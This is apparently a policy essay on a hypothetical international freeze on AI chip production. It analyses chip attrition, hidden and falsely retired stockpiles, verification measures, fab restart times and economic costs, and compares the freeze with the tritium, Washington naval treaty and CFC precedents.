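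Stored chips would probably last longer than working ones, because electromigration, solder cracks and the corrosion that destroyed Titan's resistors all occur mainly in powered chips. But no published failure record appears to cover AI chips stored for years, and moisture might damage badly packed chips.

In the earlier example, an H100 earned about $9,100 a year more than it cost to run, so hiding 100,000 of them in storage would mean giving up about $910 million a year. Few companies would do this on their own, but a government might if it thought the chips could decide a future AI race.

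### Why hidden chips matter more over time

Attrition shrinks the declared stock but not chips in cold storage. If a state hides an amount equal to a share h of its declared stock, that share changes as follows:

hidden share after t years = h × ((1 − f) ÷ (1 − d))^t

Here d is the annual loss rate of the declared stock, and f is the fraction of the hidden stock that fails or is found by inspectors each year. In the next table, the hidden share starts at 1.5 percent and f is set to zero.

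| Annual loss rate of declared chips | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 4% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 9% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 14% | 130% |

At likely loss rates, the hidden share grows slowly, but it limits what attrition can achieve. Suppose a state could secretly divert 5 percent of its declared chips, and that these would at first outnumber its hidden stock by more than three to one. At a 9 percent annual loss rate, the number it could divert would fall to the size of the hidden stock after about 13 years. Half of its secret computing power would then come from chips that weren't wearing out, so further attrition would do less and less to lengthen its breakout time.

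If the United States and China each hid 1.5 percent of the chips they are expected to have at the end of 2026, the United States would also keep far more computing power, about 615,000 H100-equivalents compared with China's 86,000. The training run that takes a million H100s 29 days would take about 47 days on the hidden US chips and 11 months on the Chinese ones. If software efficiency improved 18-fold in five years, as in the earlier estimate, the same run would take less than three days in the United States and 19 days in China. Negotiators should therefore limit the number of H100-equivalents that could be missing, instead of accepting the same percentage for both sides.

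Under Plan A, the hidden share would shrink instead. Once total computing power had grown 100-fold, a hidden 1.5 percent of the original stock would be 0.015 percent of the total. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project could still reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Under a freeze, the other parties would have fewer declared chips each year to stay ahead of a hidden project. However, if the freeze slowed software progress, the hidden project would benefit less from outside research.

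Continued searches would limit the hidden share of chips. If inspectors found 5 percent of the hidden chips each year, that share would reach 2.3 percent after ten years at a 9 percent loss rate, instead of 3.9 percent without them. If inspectors found more than 9 percent a year, the share would shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments would need to search for hidden capacity only when an agreement began, if they controlled all new chips. That would be true only if the first search found nearly everything. Governments could make later discoveries more likely by rewarding informants and letting owners declare forgotten or hidden chips without punishment.

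States might also want to store some chips openly. Forethought notes that Plan A allows this, with the United States holding 80 percent of the stored computing power, China 8 percent and other countries 12 percent. If American and Chinese data centers were destroyed, the American advantage over China would return to about ten to one.

Openly storing chips during a freeze would preserve ones that would otherwise wear out. If a state stored half its chips and ran the rest, losing 9 percent of the running chips each year, it would still have 69 percent of its stock after ten years, compared with 39 percent if it ran them all. An agreement could prevent this by requiring each party's total, including stored chips, to fall by a fixed percentage every year. This declining ceiling would also work if owners made their chips last longer by legitimate means. However, parties would sometimes have to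 give up working chips, which attrition was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Working chips reported as dead

False retirement means reporting a working chip as dead and moving it somewhere else. If a state puts the chips in cold storage, the amount it hides is:

hidden chips after t years = original stock × (r − d) ÷ r × (1 − (1 − r)^t)

If a state reports losing 9 percent of its chips a year but really loses 4 percent, it will have hidden 21 percent of its original stock after five years and 34 percent after ten. By the tenth year, its declared stock will be down to 39 percent of the original, so it will have nearly as many hidden chips as declared ones. After five years, the hidden stock would be about 8.6 million H100-equivalents for the United States and about 1.2 million for China.

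Failure statistics alone wouldn't reliably expose false retirement. In a group of 10,000 chips with a 4 percent annual loss rate, about 400 would fail in a year, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 40. If the owner reported 900, inspectors would know chance was an unlikely explanation. But heat, poor maintenance or a bad batch could explain the difference, and a state could claim its chips had a defect like Titan's. Inspectors could compare failure rates for the same model at several sites and check whether the chips' error records supported the claim.

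A surrender rule would work better. Inspectors would count every chip as working until its owner handed it over, so the owner couldn't reduce its declared stock just by reporting failures. Some chips would be lost to fire or theft. The agreement could allow for a small number of such losses, but a party with many unexplained losses would have to accept more searches or give up some of its permitted stock.

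The rule depends on a register listing each chip's serial number, model, owner and location. If 1.5 percent of the registered chips were missing, inspectors who checked a random sample of 200 on unannounced visits would have a 95 percent chance of discovering at least one missing chip. These checks would not detect chips that had never been registered.

Serial numbers are easy to copy. Allen quotes an investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers duplicated the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other servers before an inspection. A state could similarly put a working chip's number on a dead module, surrender the module and keep the chip.

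That trick requires dead modules from outside the register. If the state used a registered one, it would later have to account for that module too. An agreement could therefore require owners to register or surrender all the dead modules they had when the freeze began, and ban imports of dead modules. Inspectors should also photograph distinctive marks on each module when they register it, because a dead chip can't respond to an electronic identity check.

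False retirement would help an owner even more under a cap that allowed replacements. Suppose an owner has 1,000 chips, of which 40 fail each year, but reports 90 failures and receives 90 new chips. The owner's declared stock stays at 1,000, but the hidden stock grows by 50 chips a year, reaching 500 after ten years. With one-for-one replacement, inspectors would release a new chip only after receiving and checking an old one. The exchange would have to be measured in computing power, because replacing an H100 with a B300 would give the owner about 2.5 times as much. Inspectors would also check that the owner hadn't removed the old chip's memory.

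An agreement meant to shrink the stock would replace only some of the surrendered chips. The parties could still have broken modules repaired at jointly run shops, where inspectors would record each module on arrival and return it to the same owner once it worked. The stock would then shrink more slowly, but owners would no longer need to take broken chips out of the inspectors' sight to have them fixed.

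## How quickly production could restart, and how a freeze compares with dismantling

A country that left a freeze could have new AI chips running in about ten months, if the fabs that supplied it had stayed busy with other products. Doubling a stock that had shrunk for ten years would take about a year and a half to two years. Dismantling the whole supply chain could stretch the wait to a decade or more, but it would cost much more.

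### From the decision to the first chips

A fab that had spent the freeze making phone processors would first have to switch designs. If the company still had its photomasks for an AI chip, it could load them within days. If inspectors had destroyed the masks, the company could make new ones from its design files, which might add a month or two. The remaining steps would take roughly this long:

| Step | Typical time |
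|---|---|
| Fabricating processor wafers | 17 weeks |
| Testing the wafers and cutting them into dies | 1–4 weeks |
| Packaging, final assembly and testing | 8 weeks |
| Delivery and installation | 3 months |

*Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) is the source of the first figure, and gives 120 days as typical for two-nanometer chips. Most current AI chips use slightly older processes, which may be quicker. The other figures are from Epoch AI, and the last is its loose estimate of the delay between a chip's sale and its first use. Together, the figures suggest that the first chips would be finished after six to seven months and running after nine to ten months. Manufacturing chips in general takes from 12 weeks to more than six months, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, so AI chips are near the slow end. Memory makers could produce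 HBM while the fab was making processors.

A party with stored dies and HBM could skip fabrication and have finished chips in about two months. Fabrication may also get faster. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, says it will make two-nanometer wafers in 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders. That would cut the time to the first finished chips to about four months, or three for an urgent order. Rapidus doesn't plan to begin mass production until 2027, so it hasn't yet shown it can meet these times at scale.

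### Warm, mothballed and dismantled plants

A fab kept warm has clean air, maintained machines and trained staff, even if it makes nothing. In a mothballed fab, the machines are still in place but switched off, and most of the staff have left. TSMC's current building program gives some idea of how long it takes to replace the machines or the whole plant. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reported in October that TSMC was installing machines in its second Arizona fab and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC also announced another three-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and expects volume production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement.

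| State of the fab | Until production resumes | Until new chips are running |
|---|---|---|
| Making other chips | Days or weeks | 10 months |
| Idle but warm | 1–3 months | 1 year |
| Mothballed | 6–12 months | 1.5 years |
| Building kept, machines removed | 1 year | 2 years |
| Demolished, suppliers intact | 15–20 months | 2–2.5 years |
| Suppliers dismantled too | – | A decade or more |

The figures for warm and mothballed fabs are guesses. If storage hasn't damaged the machines already in place, restarting them should take no longer than installing new ones. The last row uses the estimate by Scher and colleagues.

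Every row except the last assumes that experienced staff and replacement machines are available. TSMC has thousands of engineers to send to Arizona, while a company that had dismissed its staff ten years earlier would have to train new ones. The knowledge needed to make an advanced chip is spread across teams at the chipmaker and its suppliers, which is one reason China has struggled to copy TSMC. Breaking up those teams might delay a restart more than removing the machines would.

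A freeze that let fabs make other chips would preserve most of this knowledge. HBM and advanced packaging lines have few other customers, so they would lose staff first and could delay a restart. But packaging capacity can grow quickly when suppliers are healthy. Epoch AI's figures show TSMC's CoWoS capacity rising from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to an expected 100,000 at the end of 2026. If governments scrapped only the packaging lines, rebuilding them at that pace would take about three years. This would be the cheapest form of dismantling because it would hardly affect phones and computers, but it would be incomplete, since Intel and Samsung have similar packaging processes.

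### How long it would take to double the stock

If production resumes at a constant rate, the time to double the stock is:

months to double = 10 + 12 × (remaining stock ÷ yearly production)

The ten months are the time until the first chips are running. The next table assumes that the stock is 57 million H100-equivalents when the freeze begins and that production restarts at the average 2026 pace, about 35 million a year. It leaves out the time factories need to reach full speed and the chips that fail in the meantime.

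| Length of freeze | Annual loss rate | Stock left, in millions | Months to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4% | 46 | 26 |
| 10 years | 4% | 38 | 23 |
| 5 years | 9% | 36 | 22 |
| 10 years | 9% | 22 | 18 |
| 20 years | 9% | 9 | 13 |

The smaller the remaining stock of chips, the sooner new production could double it. Chips wearing out would also free up space and power in data centers. After ten years of losing 9 percent of chips a year, twice the remaining stock would still fit within the original buildings and power supplies.

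New chips wouldn't help with a short training run. The run in the earlier breakout example takes a million H100s about a month, so it would finish long before the first new chip arrived. Restart times would matter in a longer contest, where both sides need many months of experiments and training after an agreement collapses, or if governments had destroyed most of the existing chips.

### The advantage of controlling the fabs

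In a longer contest, the party with access to the best fabs would pull ahead. Suppose that both countries restarted production at once, with the United States getting 72 percent of the world's 35 million new H100-equivalents a year, its recent share. China would make 500,000 a year, its estimated 2026 output using Chinese memory. This is how their stocks would compare two years later:

| Before the restart | US stock, in millions | China's stock, in millions | Ratio | New chips' share of US stock |
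|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attrition | 70 | 6.3 | 11:1 | 42% |
| 10 years at 4% | 57 | 4.4 | 13:1 | 52% |
| 10 years at 9% | 45 | 2.8 | 16:1 | 65% |
| 20 years at 9% | 36 | 1.4 | 25:1 | 83% |
| All chips destroyed, fabs kept | 29 | 0.6 | 50:1 | 100% |

The ratio on the day of the restart would be about seven to one in the first four rows. Chips wearing out on both sides wouldn't change the ratio, but would make each country's position depend more on its fabs. Destroying every chip but leaving the fabs intact would be the worst outcome for China in a long contest, even though both countries would start with no chips.

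China could lower this ratio by expanding production before a freeze. If it could make 15 million H100-equivalents a year, as in the optimistic scenario for 2030, the ratio after ten years at 9 percent and a two-year restart would be only about 2.3 to one. China would therefore have a reason to delay signing until its memory makers had caught up.

The American advantage also depends on other governments. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, and according to 张, it will build 13 more plants there in the next few years and five or six elsewhere. HBM comes mainly from South Korea. A blockade of Taiwan or a refusal by the Taiwanese or South Korean government could prevent a restart. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without being a party to the agreement. It already does this for its nuclear facilities, under an arrangement with the United States and the International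 Atomic Energy Agency.

### Four ways to reduce usable computing power

Governments could also switch chips off, move them out of their owners' control or destroy them. The table's times for these three methods are rough estimates.

| Method | Time to halve usable computing power | Time to reverse | Main cost | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | 17 years at 4%, 7 years at 9% | About 2 years | Lost growth | Factories and all remaining chips |
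| Monitored power-off | Weeks to months | Hours to days | Lost services | That chips stay off |
| Relocation | Months to years | Depends on the host | Moving, new data centers | Chips at the new sites |
| Destroying chips only | Months | 2–3 years | Lost chips and services | Destruction, then factories |
| Destroying chips and supply chain | Months to years | A decade or more | All of the above, plus other advanced chips | Destruction, then any rebuilding |

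Article VII of the MIRI draft would require owners to switch off AI hardware if the coalition's technical body could not be sure they were using it only for permitted work. Inspectors or other approved monitoring would then continually confirm that it stayed off. The draft includes this as a fallback for failed verification, but governments could also use it to reduce computing power, beginning with the largest sites. One schedule that Scher and colleagues discuss would bring every data center with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days.

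Switching chips off is fast, and it is relatively easy to check because a running data center uses a lot of electricity. It would make secret cheating difficult but would hardly delay open cheating, because a government could expel the inspectors and turn the chips back on. Switched-off chips also barely wear out, so the stock would stay large.

Remote deactivation could make powering off chips harder to reverse. The draft allows for on-chip mechanisms that would let the coalition disable chips if it could not verify compliance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering by a capable government. They think adding them to existing chips could take one or two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips.

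*AI 2040*'s Plan A would relocate each country's data centers to places where its rival could destroy them. Forethought points out that destroying a violator's data centers would not be enough if its fabs survived, since it could quickly build more. Plan A therefore also puts fabs and robot factories within the rival's reach, so carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. Relocation also gets harder with three powers. If Europe split its data centers between sites within American reach and sites within Chinese reach, neither country could disable all of them alone.

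A freeze would make relocation more practical because governments would lose less by carrying out the threat. If the violator's fabs had been idle but kept ready to restart, governments would also have about a year before it had replacement chips running. That delay would be much shorter if the violator had spare chips in storage.

People who favor dismantling the supply chain argue that it would avoid a choice between mass surveillance and letting dangerous AI spread. If the chips no longer existed, governments would have much less reason to monitor everyone's computer use. Like a freeze, the plan relies on the supply chain being concentrated. Governments would buy out the affected companies and buy any chips they had not yet found from their owners, perhaps above the market price. Supporters expect consumers to lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have improved only modestly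 in recent years. They also want to act early, before chipmaking skills spread and AI needs fewer chips.

Destruction is the easiest method to verify for an individual chip. Under the MIRI draft, a decommissioned chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction. After that, nobody would need to inspect it again. Governments would still have to look for hidden chips and keep track of engineers who could help rebuild the industry.

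Hidden chips are a stronger objection to dismantling than to a freeze. A secret stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.2 percent of the 57 million expected at the end of 2026. If governments destroyed 99 percent of the declared chips, the secret stock would equal 18 percent of the declared chips that remained. The other parties would also need years to rebuild their computing power, so they would have to rely on sanctions or force to stop a hidden project.

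The cost of dismantling depends on how much of the supply chain is dismantled. Sparing the fabs that make phone and computer processors would lower the cost, but it would leave much of the knowledge and equipment needed for a restart, so the plan couldn't guarantee a ten-year delay.

### What a freeze would cost

Nvidia would lose the most. It reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, or about $430 billion a year at that rate. Data centers brought in 93 percent of its total revenue that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and its net income was $65.3 billion.

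TSMC's revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reported that 68 percent of it came from high-performance computing and 21 percent from smartphones. High-performance computing includes processors for ordinary computers and servers, so TSMC would directly lose at most $32 billion a quarter. TSMC had also planned to invest at least $60 billion in 2026, partly in plants that would have too few orders during a freeze.

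SK hynix (2026) reported quarterly revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, or about $62.8 billion (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). The company doesn't make all of this from AI accelerators. It also sells ordinary memory and storage, but the AI boom has raised the price of those products too.

Adding these losses together would count some money twice, because Nvidia pays TSMC and SK hynix out of its own revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimated that the four leading American chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024.

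The wider economy would suffer as well. In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Harpaz expects losses in the trillions of dollars, a severe market correction and probably a recession. Seven technology companies that depend heavily on AI made up 34 percent of the S&P 500's value in early 2026, and AI investment accounted for 20 to 40 percent of US economic growth in 2025. Harpaz considers such a recession survivable and argues that waiting would make it worse, because the economy depends more on AI spending each year.

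#### Dearer AI, science and medicine

Users would have less computing power than they expected, but not much less than they had before the freeze. If the stock shrank by 4 percent in the first year, it would have been 2.7 times as large had it kept growing 2.6-fold a year instead. If customers spent the same total amount on computing either way, each unit would cost 2.7 times as much with the freeze.

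A ban on large training runs would offset some of this. If running finished models already takes 85 percent of AI computing, giving users the rest would increase their supply by about 18 percent. If 4 percent of computing power were then lost each year, users would have at least as much as before for about four years. More efficient software could keep prices down for longer.

Researchers also use these chips for weather models, medical imaging and other scientific work. Harpaz acknowledges that a halt would disrupt all of this work, even with existing chips still running. The main risk is that hospitals and universities would have to compete with technology companies for a fixed supply. Governments could reserve chips for hospitals and universities, which would be much cheaper than exempting new production.

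#### Whether factories could make something else

Processor fabs could most easily switch to other chips. AI used only about an eighth of advanced wafers in 2025, though Epoch AI expects that share to grow as Nvidia moves to the three-nanometer process. Packaging lines would have the fewest other uses.

Memory makers could convert some HBM capacity to ordinary memory, which is also scarce. 董 (2026) reported in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that SK hynix's customers wanted more than twice as much memory as it could supply, and that it had effectively sold all its capacity through 2029. But much of that demand, including demand for ordinary server memory, comes from AI data centers. A freeze would probably lower memory prices, which would help buyers of phones and computers and hurt SK hynix.

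Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, doubts that other products could support advanced chipmaking. In *AI helped save the chip industry* (2025), he argued that few customers outside AI want to pay for increasingly expensive chips, and that much of the technology in AI processors has little use elsewhere. He was worried about a collapse in AI demand, which has not happened, but a freeze would affect chipmakers similarly. If Kumar is right, chipmakers would stop investing in new processes and some suppliers would close. A long freeze would then gradually dismantle part of the supply chain, and restarting would take longer than the ten months estimated above.

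### Whether people would accept lost production more easily

The case for a freeze over dismantling is that owners keep their working chips. If the American government seized existing chips, the Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate the owners. At $20,000 per H100-equivalent, which is close to what the B200's estimated launch price implies, replacing the expected world stock would cost about $1.1 trillion. A ban on making new chips would probably create fewer claims for compensation, because companies would lose future profits instead of property.

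A freeze would also make existing chips more valuable. If owners rented out the whole stock 70 percent of the time, each $1 increase in the hourly rental price would bring them about $350 billion more a year. The big cloud companies could gain from this scarcity, though they would lose the growth that many of their investors expect. Destroying their chips would give them no such benefit unless governments compensated them.

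The case against a freeze is that lost production eventually costs more. At its present pace, Nvidia alone would lose $1.1 trillion in data center revenue in less than three years. Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the damage but have little influence over an agreement between the United States and China. Some losses would involve existing property and contracts. TSMC would have half-finished fabs, and SK hynix has signed long-term supply agreements with 14 major customers, usually for five years and with deposits.

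These companies would have a strong incentive to lobby against the freeze every year. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against restrictions on its exports. A buyout of existing chips would be harder to start, but once the government had paid the owners and destroyed the chips, the owners would have less reason to keep opposing it. A freeze is probably easier to begin than dismantling but harder to maintain. Governments could make it last longer by compensating chipmakers each year, for example by paying them to keep skilled staff on other work, but this would also make it easier to restart production.

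## What earlier production freezes achieved

The closest precedents for a freeze on AI chips are the halts in production of tritium, battleships and ozone-depleting gases. Governments never agreed to stop making tritium, but the United States went almost two decades without new supplies and kept its warheads working by reusing tritium from dismantled ones. A treaty stopped most battleship construction for nearly 15 years, though navies shrank almost entirely by scrapping ships rather than letting them wear out. The ban on ozone-depleting gases came closest to a freeze in which existing stock gradually runs down, and it has largely succeeded despite smuggling and several years of illegal production.

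### Tritium in nuclear warheads

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes the first stage of a nuclear warhead explode with much more force. In *Awash in Tritium*, Cochran, Paine and Norris (1991) estimated that American warheads that used tritium needed about 4 grams each on average. About 5.5 percent of any supply decays each year, so half is gone after 12.3 years and warheads need regular refills. In a 2020 essay for SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, Robert Kelley wrote that the fission stage of Britain's 100-kiloton Trident warhead would yield only 0.3 kilotons without tritium.

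A halt to tritium production would therefore disarm a state gradually. Loy (2024), in *Tritium Matters*, found what may be the first public mention of the idea in a 1981 report by Alfred Peaslee of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who saw it as a danger. Peaslee warned that a production cutoff would disable half of the weapons that used tritium in about a decade. In September 1988 J. Carson Mark, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, turned the danger into a proposal. With colleagues, Mark argued in the journal *Science* that the United States and the Soviet Union should stop making tritium and cut their arsenals at the rate it decayed. If every warhead needs the same amount, the number a country can supply is:

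warheads after t years = warheads at the start × 0.945^t

The United States had about 23,000 warheads in 1988. Without new tritium, it would have had enough for about 13,000 of them after ten years and 7,400 after 20.

The question was urgent because the government had just shut down its tritium reactors in South Carolina for safety reasons. In a June 1988 memo quoted by Loy, the Energy Department called a tritium freeze "a dangerously simplistic idea". It argued that tritium had many legitimate uses and that the International Atomic Energy Agency would need new technology and procedures to verify a ban. *To Be Flexible on Arms, Reactors Must Be Reopened* (1989), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, objected that the shutdown amounted to unilateral disarmament, and cited estimates that the Soviet Union could produce five to six times as much nuclear material. This is a good argument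 against an accidental freeze by one side, but Mark's proposal would have bound both sides.

Verifying a freeze was a real problem because small amounts of tritium matter. Kalinowski and Colschen (1995), in *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, proposed controls on every route that could divert more than one gram a year, enough to replace a year's decay in four or five warheads. Kelley thought inspectors could do this by extending the existing safeguards on uranium and plutonium and by sampling the air for leaked tritium. Rahman (2026), in *Tritium's Challenge to Disarmament Irreversibility*, is more worried about secret production in research reactors or accelerators. Hoarding would be a smaller problem, since a hidden supply decays as fast as a declared one. India and Pakistan could also escape the effects of a freeze, because they may have weapons that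 use no tritium.

#### How retired warheads postponed the shortage

When the United States dismantled a warhead, it recovered the tritium and used it to refill others. As the planned arsenal shrank, the expected date of the shortage moved years later. The table includes later estimates from *The Department of Energy's Tritium Production Program* (Rowberg 2001), a report for Congress.

| Source of the estimate | Assumed arsenal | New tritium needed by |
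|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times opinion piece, 1989 | Existing warheads | Summer 1989 |
| Cochran and colleagues, 1991 | 12,000 warheads from 2000 | 2000 |
| Cochran and colleagues, 1991 | 6,200 by 2010 | 2009 |
| Cochran and colleagues, 1991 | 4,000 by 2010 | 2014 |
| Rowberg, 2001 | Limits of the START I treaty | 2005 |
| Rowberg, 2001 | Lower limits of START II | 2011 |

The supply lasted because the number of warheads fell about as fast as the tritium decayed, as the second row shows. Between 1988 and 2000, the stockpile fell from 23,000 warheads to 12,000, a cut of 48 percent, while 49 percent of the tritium decayed.

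The date also depended on how much tritium the government wanted in reserve. In 1990 the Energy Department added a requirement for a five-year reserve, which Cochran and colleagues considered a way of justifying new reactors. With that reserve, the supply would have fallen short in 1995. Cochran and colleagues assumed that the department had freed about 2 kilograms of tritium, roughly what the whole arsenal lost to decay in four or five months, by moving containers between factories and bases more efficiently. The Los Angeles Times' *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable* reported that independent experts also suggested refilling warheads only partially, with enough gas for two or three years.

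The United States relied on recycled tritium until 2003, when it began making more in a commercial power reactor in Tennessee. War on the Rocks reports that the first harvest, in 2007, yielded only 223 grams. By then about two thirds of the 1988 supply had decayed. Decay limited the size of the arsenal, but the arsenal shrank at least as quickly because the Cold War ended, so the limit does not seem to have forced any cuts.

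### The battleship holiday

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a naval treaty in Washington on February 6, 1922. It banned most construction of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, for ten years from November 12, 1921. After that, a navy could replace a ship once it was 20 years old and could start building the replacement three years earlier. As exceptions to the ban, Britain could build two new battleships immediately if it scrapped four older ones once the new ones were finished, and France and Italy could start replacements in 1927.

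The treaty also set long-term limits for each navy of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog. Japan accepted three fifths of the American total partly because the American fleet would have to shrink. The head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw this as an advantage, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. A rival to the leader in AI chips might accept an unequal limit for the same reason.

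#### What scrapping did and what attrition did

Scrapping accounted for nearly all of the reduction in capital ships. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies give up 66 capital ships, totaling about 1.9 million tons, many of them unfinished or only planned. The final agreement kept most of these cuts. Of the 15 capital ships that the United States had under construction, it completed two, converted two into aircraft carriers and scrapped 11.

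The treaty let the five navies keep 70 capital ships, and accidents destroyed only one of these during the ten-year holiday, a loss rate of about 0.1 percent a year. That ship was the French battleship *France*, which hit a rock in 1922. Retiring ships at 20 would remove 5 percent a year from a fleet with evenly spread ages, but these fleets were young. After the United States finished its last two battleships, the oldest ones it kept dated from 1911, so they reached 20 only as the holiday was ending.

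When that time came, governments extended the holiday. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, barred them from starting replacements from 1931 to 1936, though France and Italy could still build the replacements they had not yet begun. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to dispose of nine more ships between them. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, signed in 1936, raised the age at which a capital ship counted as old to 26 years. Navies that could not buy new ships found reasons to keep the old ones longer, as owners of AI chips would in a freeze.

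#### Where the effort went

The Washington treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number. Under Article XI of the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), warships other than capital ships and carriers could not exceed 10,000 tons, and another article limited their guns to eight inches. Navies soon treated these limits as targets and built a new class of large cruisers. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser numbers in 1927, and the three largest navies did not accept a cap until 1930.

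The cap on total aircraft carrier tonnage was high enough to allow a great deal of building. The United States and Japan each converted two unfinished capital ships into large carriers. In the Second World War, carriers proved more important than the battleships that had most worried the negotiators.

Navies also improved their old battleships. The treaty allowed them to add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, and they installed new engines and fire-control equipment. By the late 1930s, Japan had raised the speed of its *Kongō*-class ships from about 26 knots to 30. There were fewer battleships than before, but the remaining ones were more capable.

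#### Verification and restart

The treaty had no inspectors. Governments had to tell each other when they authorized, started and finished a replacement ship, and what its main dimensions were. This worked well for counting battleships, since foreign naval attachés could easily see one in a shipyard, but badly for checking the size of ships. Japan and Italy built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit while reporting that they were within it. Britain learned that one Italian cruiser, the *Gorizia*, was over the limit only when it needed repairs in a British dry dock at Gibraltar in 1936.

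Retirement could also be reversed. Under the 1930 treaty, Japan removed armor and a gun turret from the battleship *Hiei* and used it as a training ship. After leaving the treaty system, Japan rebuilt the *Hiei* as a battleship and sent it to war. The Washington treaty's usual rule was safer because it required owners to make a scrapped ship permanently unfit for combat.

In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits ended on December 31, 1936. Britain started building the battleship *King George V* the next day, and the ship entered service almost four years later. Long inactivity had reduced Britain's ability to make heavy armor, so in 1938 it ordered some from Czechoslovakia. A freeze that left chip factories idle for as long could cause similar shortages when production restarted.

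### Ozone-depleting gases

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. They later agreed to end production, apart from a few exempted uses, by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing countries. Owners could keep their equipment, so the CFCs already in it continued to leak out.

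How quickly the gas escaped depended on what it was used in. Car air conditioners leaked enough to need refilling every few years, while insulating foam releases its gas over decades. CFC-11, a common foam ingredient, lasts about 50 years on average once in the air, so without new emissions its concentration would fall about 2 percent a year.

#### Stockpiles and smuggling

Companies stockpiled CFCs before the ban and could legally sell them afterward. Owners also recovered gas from discarded equipment and reused it. Recycling became an organized system for halons, related gases that extinguish fires. Developed countries stopped making halons at the start of 1994, but aircraft still carry recycled halons. As with tritium, recycling allowed the most valuable uses to continue long after production ended.

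A black market in CFCs developed. In the 1990s the American government taxed CFCs heavily and cut production, while factories in Russia and developing countries kept making them cheaply. Smugglers often labeled new CFCs as recycled, because the rules for recycled gas were looser and chemical tests could not easily distinguish new from recycled. Estimates of the worldwide illegal trade in the mid-1990s exceeded 10,000 tonnes a year. Governments responded with import and export licenses, and foreign donors paid Russia to close its factories in 2000.

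Smuggling declined as old equipment wore out and owners switched to substitutes. The first substitutes, HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though much less, so governments had to restrict them. The next group, HFCs, did not damage the ozone layer but were powerful greenhouse gases, so countries agreed in 2016 to reduce them too.

#### The illegal production of CFC-11

The protocol relies on governments to report their own production and trade, and has no inspectors who can search factories. By 2010, reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. Scientists could check these reports independently because they had measured the gas at remote stations for decades.

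In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain the increase, so the researchers concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

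Finding the source took another year. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers in 2018, and 18 companies confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. There were too few stations near other possible sources to identify the rest.

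China increased its inspections and prosecutions, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had returned to about their earlier level. Atmospheric measurements had revealed a violation that official reports had missed, but scientists published the finding more than five years after emissions began to rise. Air samples also measured only the CFC-11 that had escaped. Much of the new CFC-11 was still inside foam, so producers had made more than scientists could measure.

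### What AI chips share with these cases

| | Tritium | Battleships | CFC-11 | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without new production | 5.5% a year, fixed by physics | About 0.1% a year from accidents | About 2% a year in the air | Probably 2–9% a year, perhaps rising with age |
| Hidden stock | Decays at the same rate | Very hard to hide | Keeps well in sealed tanks | Hardly wears out when unpowered |
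| Signs of secret production | Reactors and some leaks | Ships in yards | A lasting trace in the air | Factories, purchases and workers |
| Getting more from the old stock | Recycling from retired warheads | Modernization | Recycling | Repair and better software |

AI chips most resemble battleships in how they are made. Both need large, specialized plants that few countries have, so other governments could probably notice a new plant. But after a treaty collapsed, a battleship took about four years to build, and other countries could watch the work, while a state with enough existing AI chips could finish a dangerous training run within weeks.

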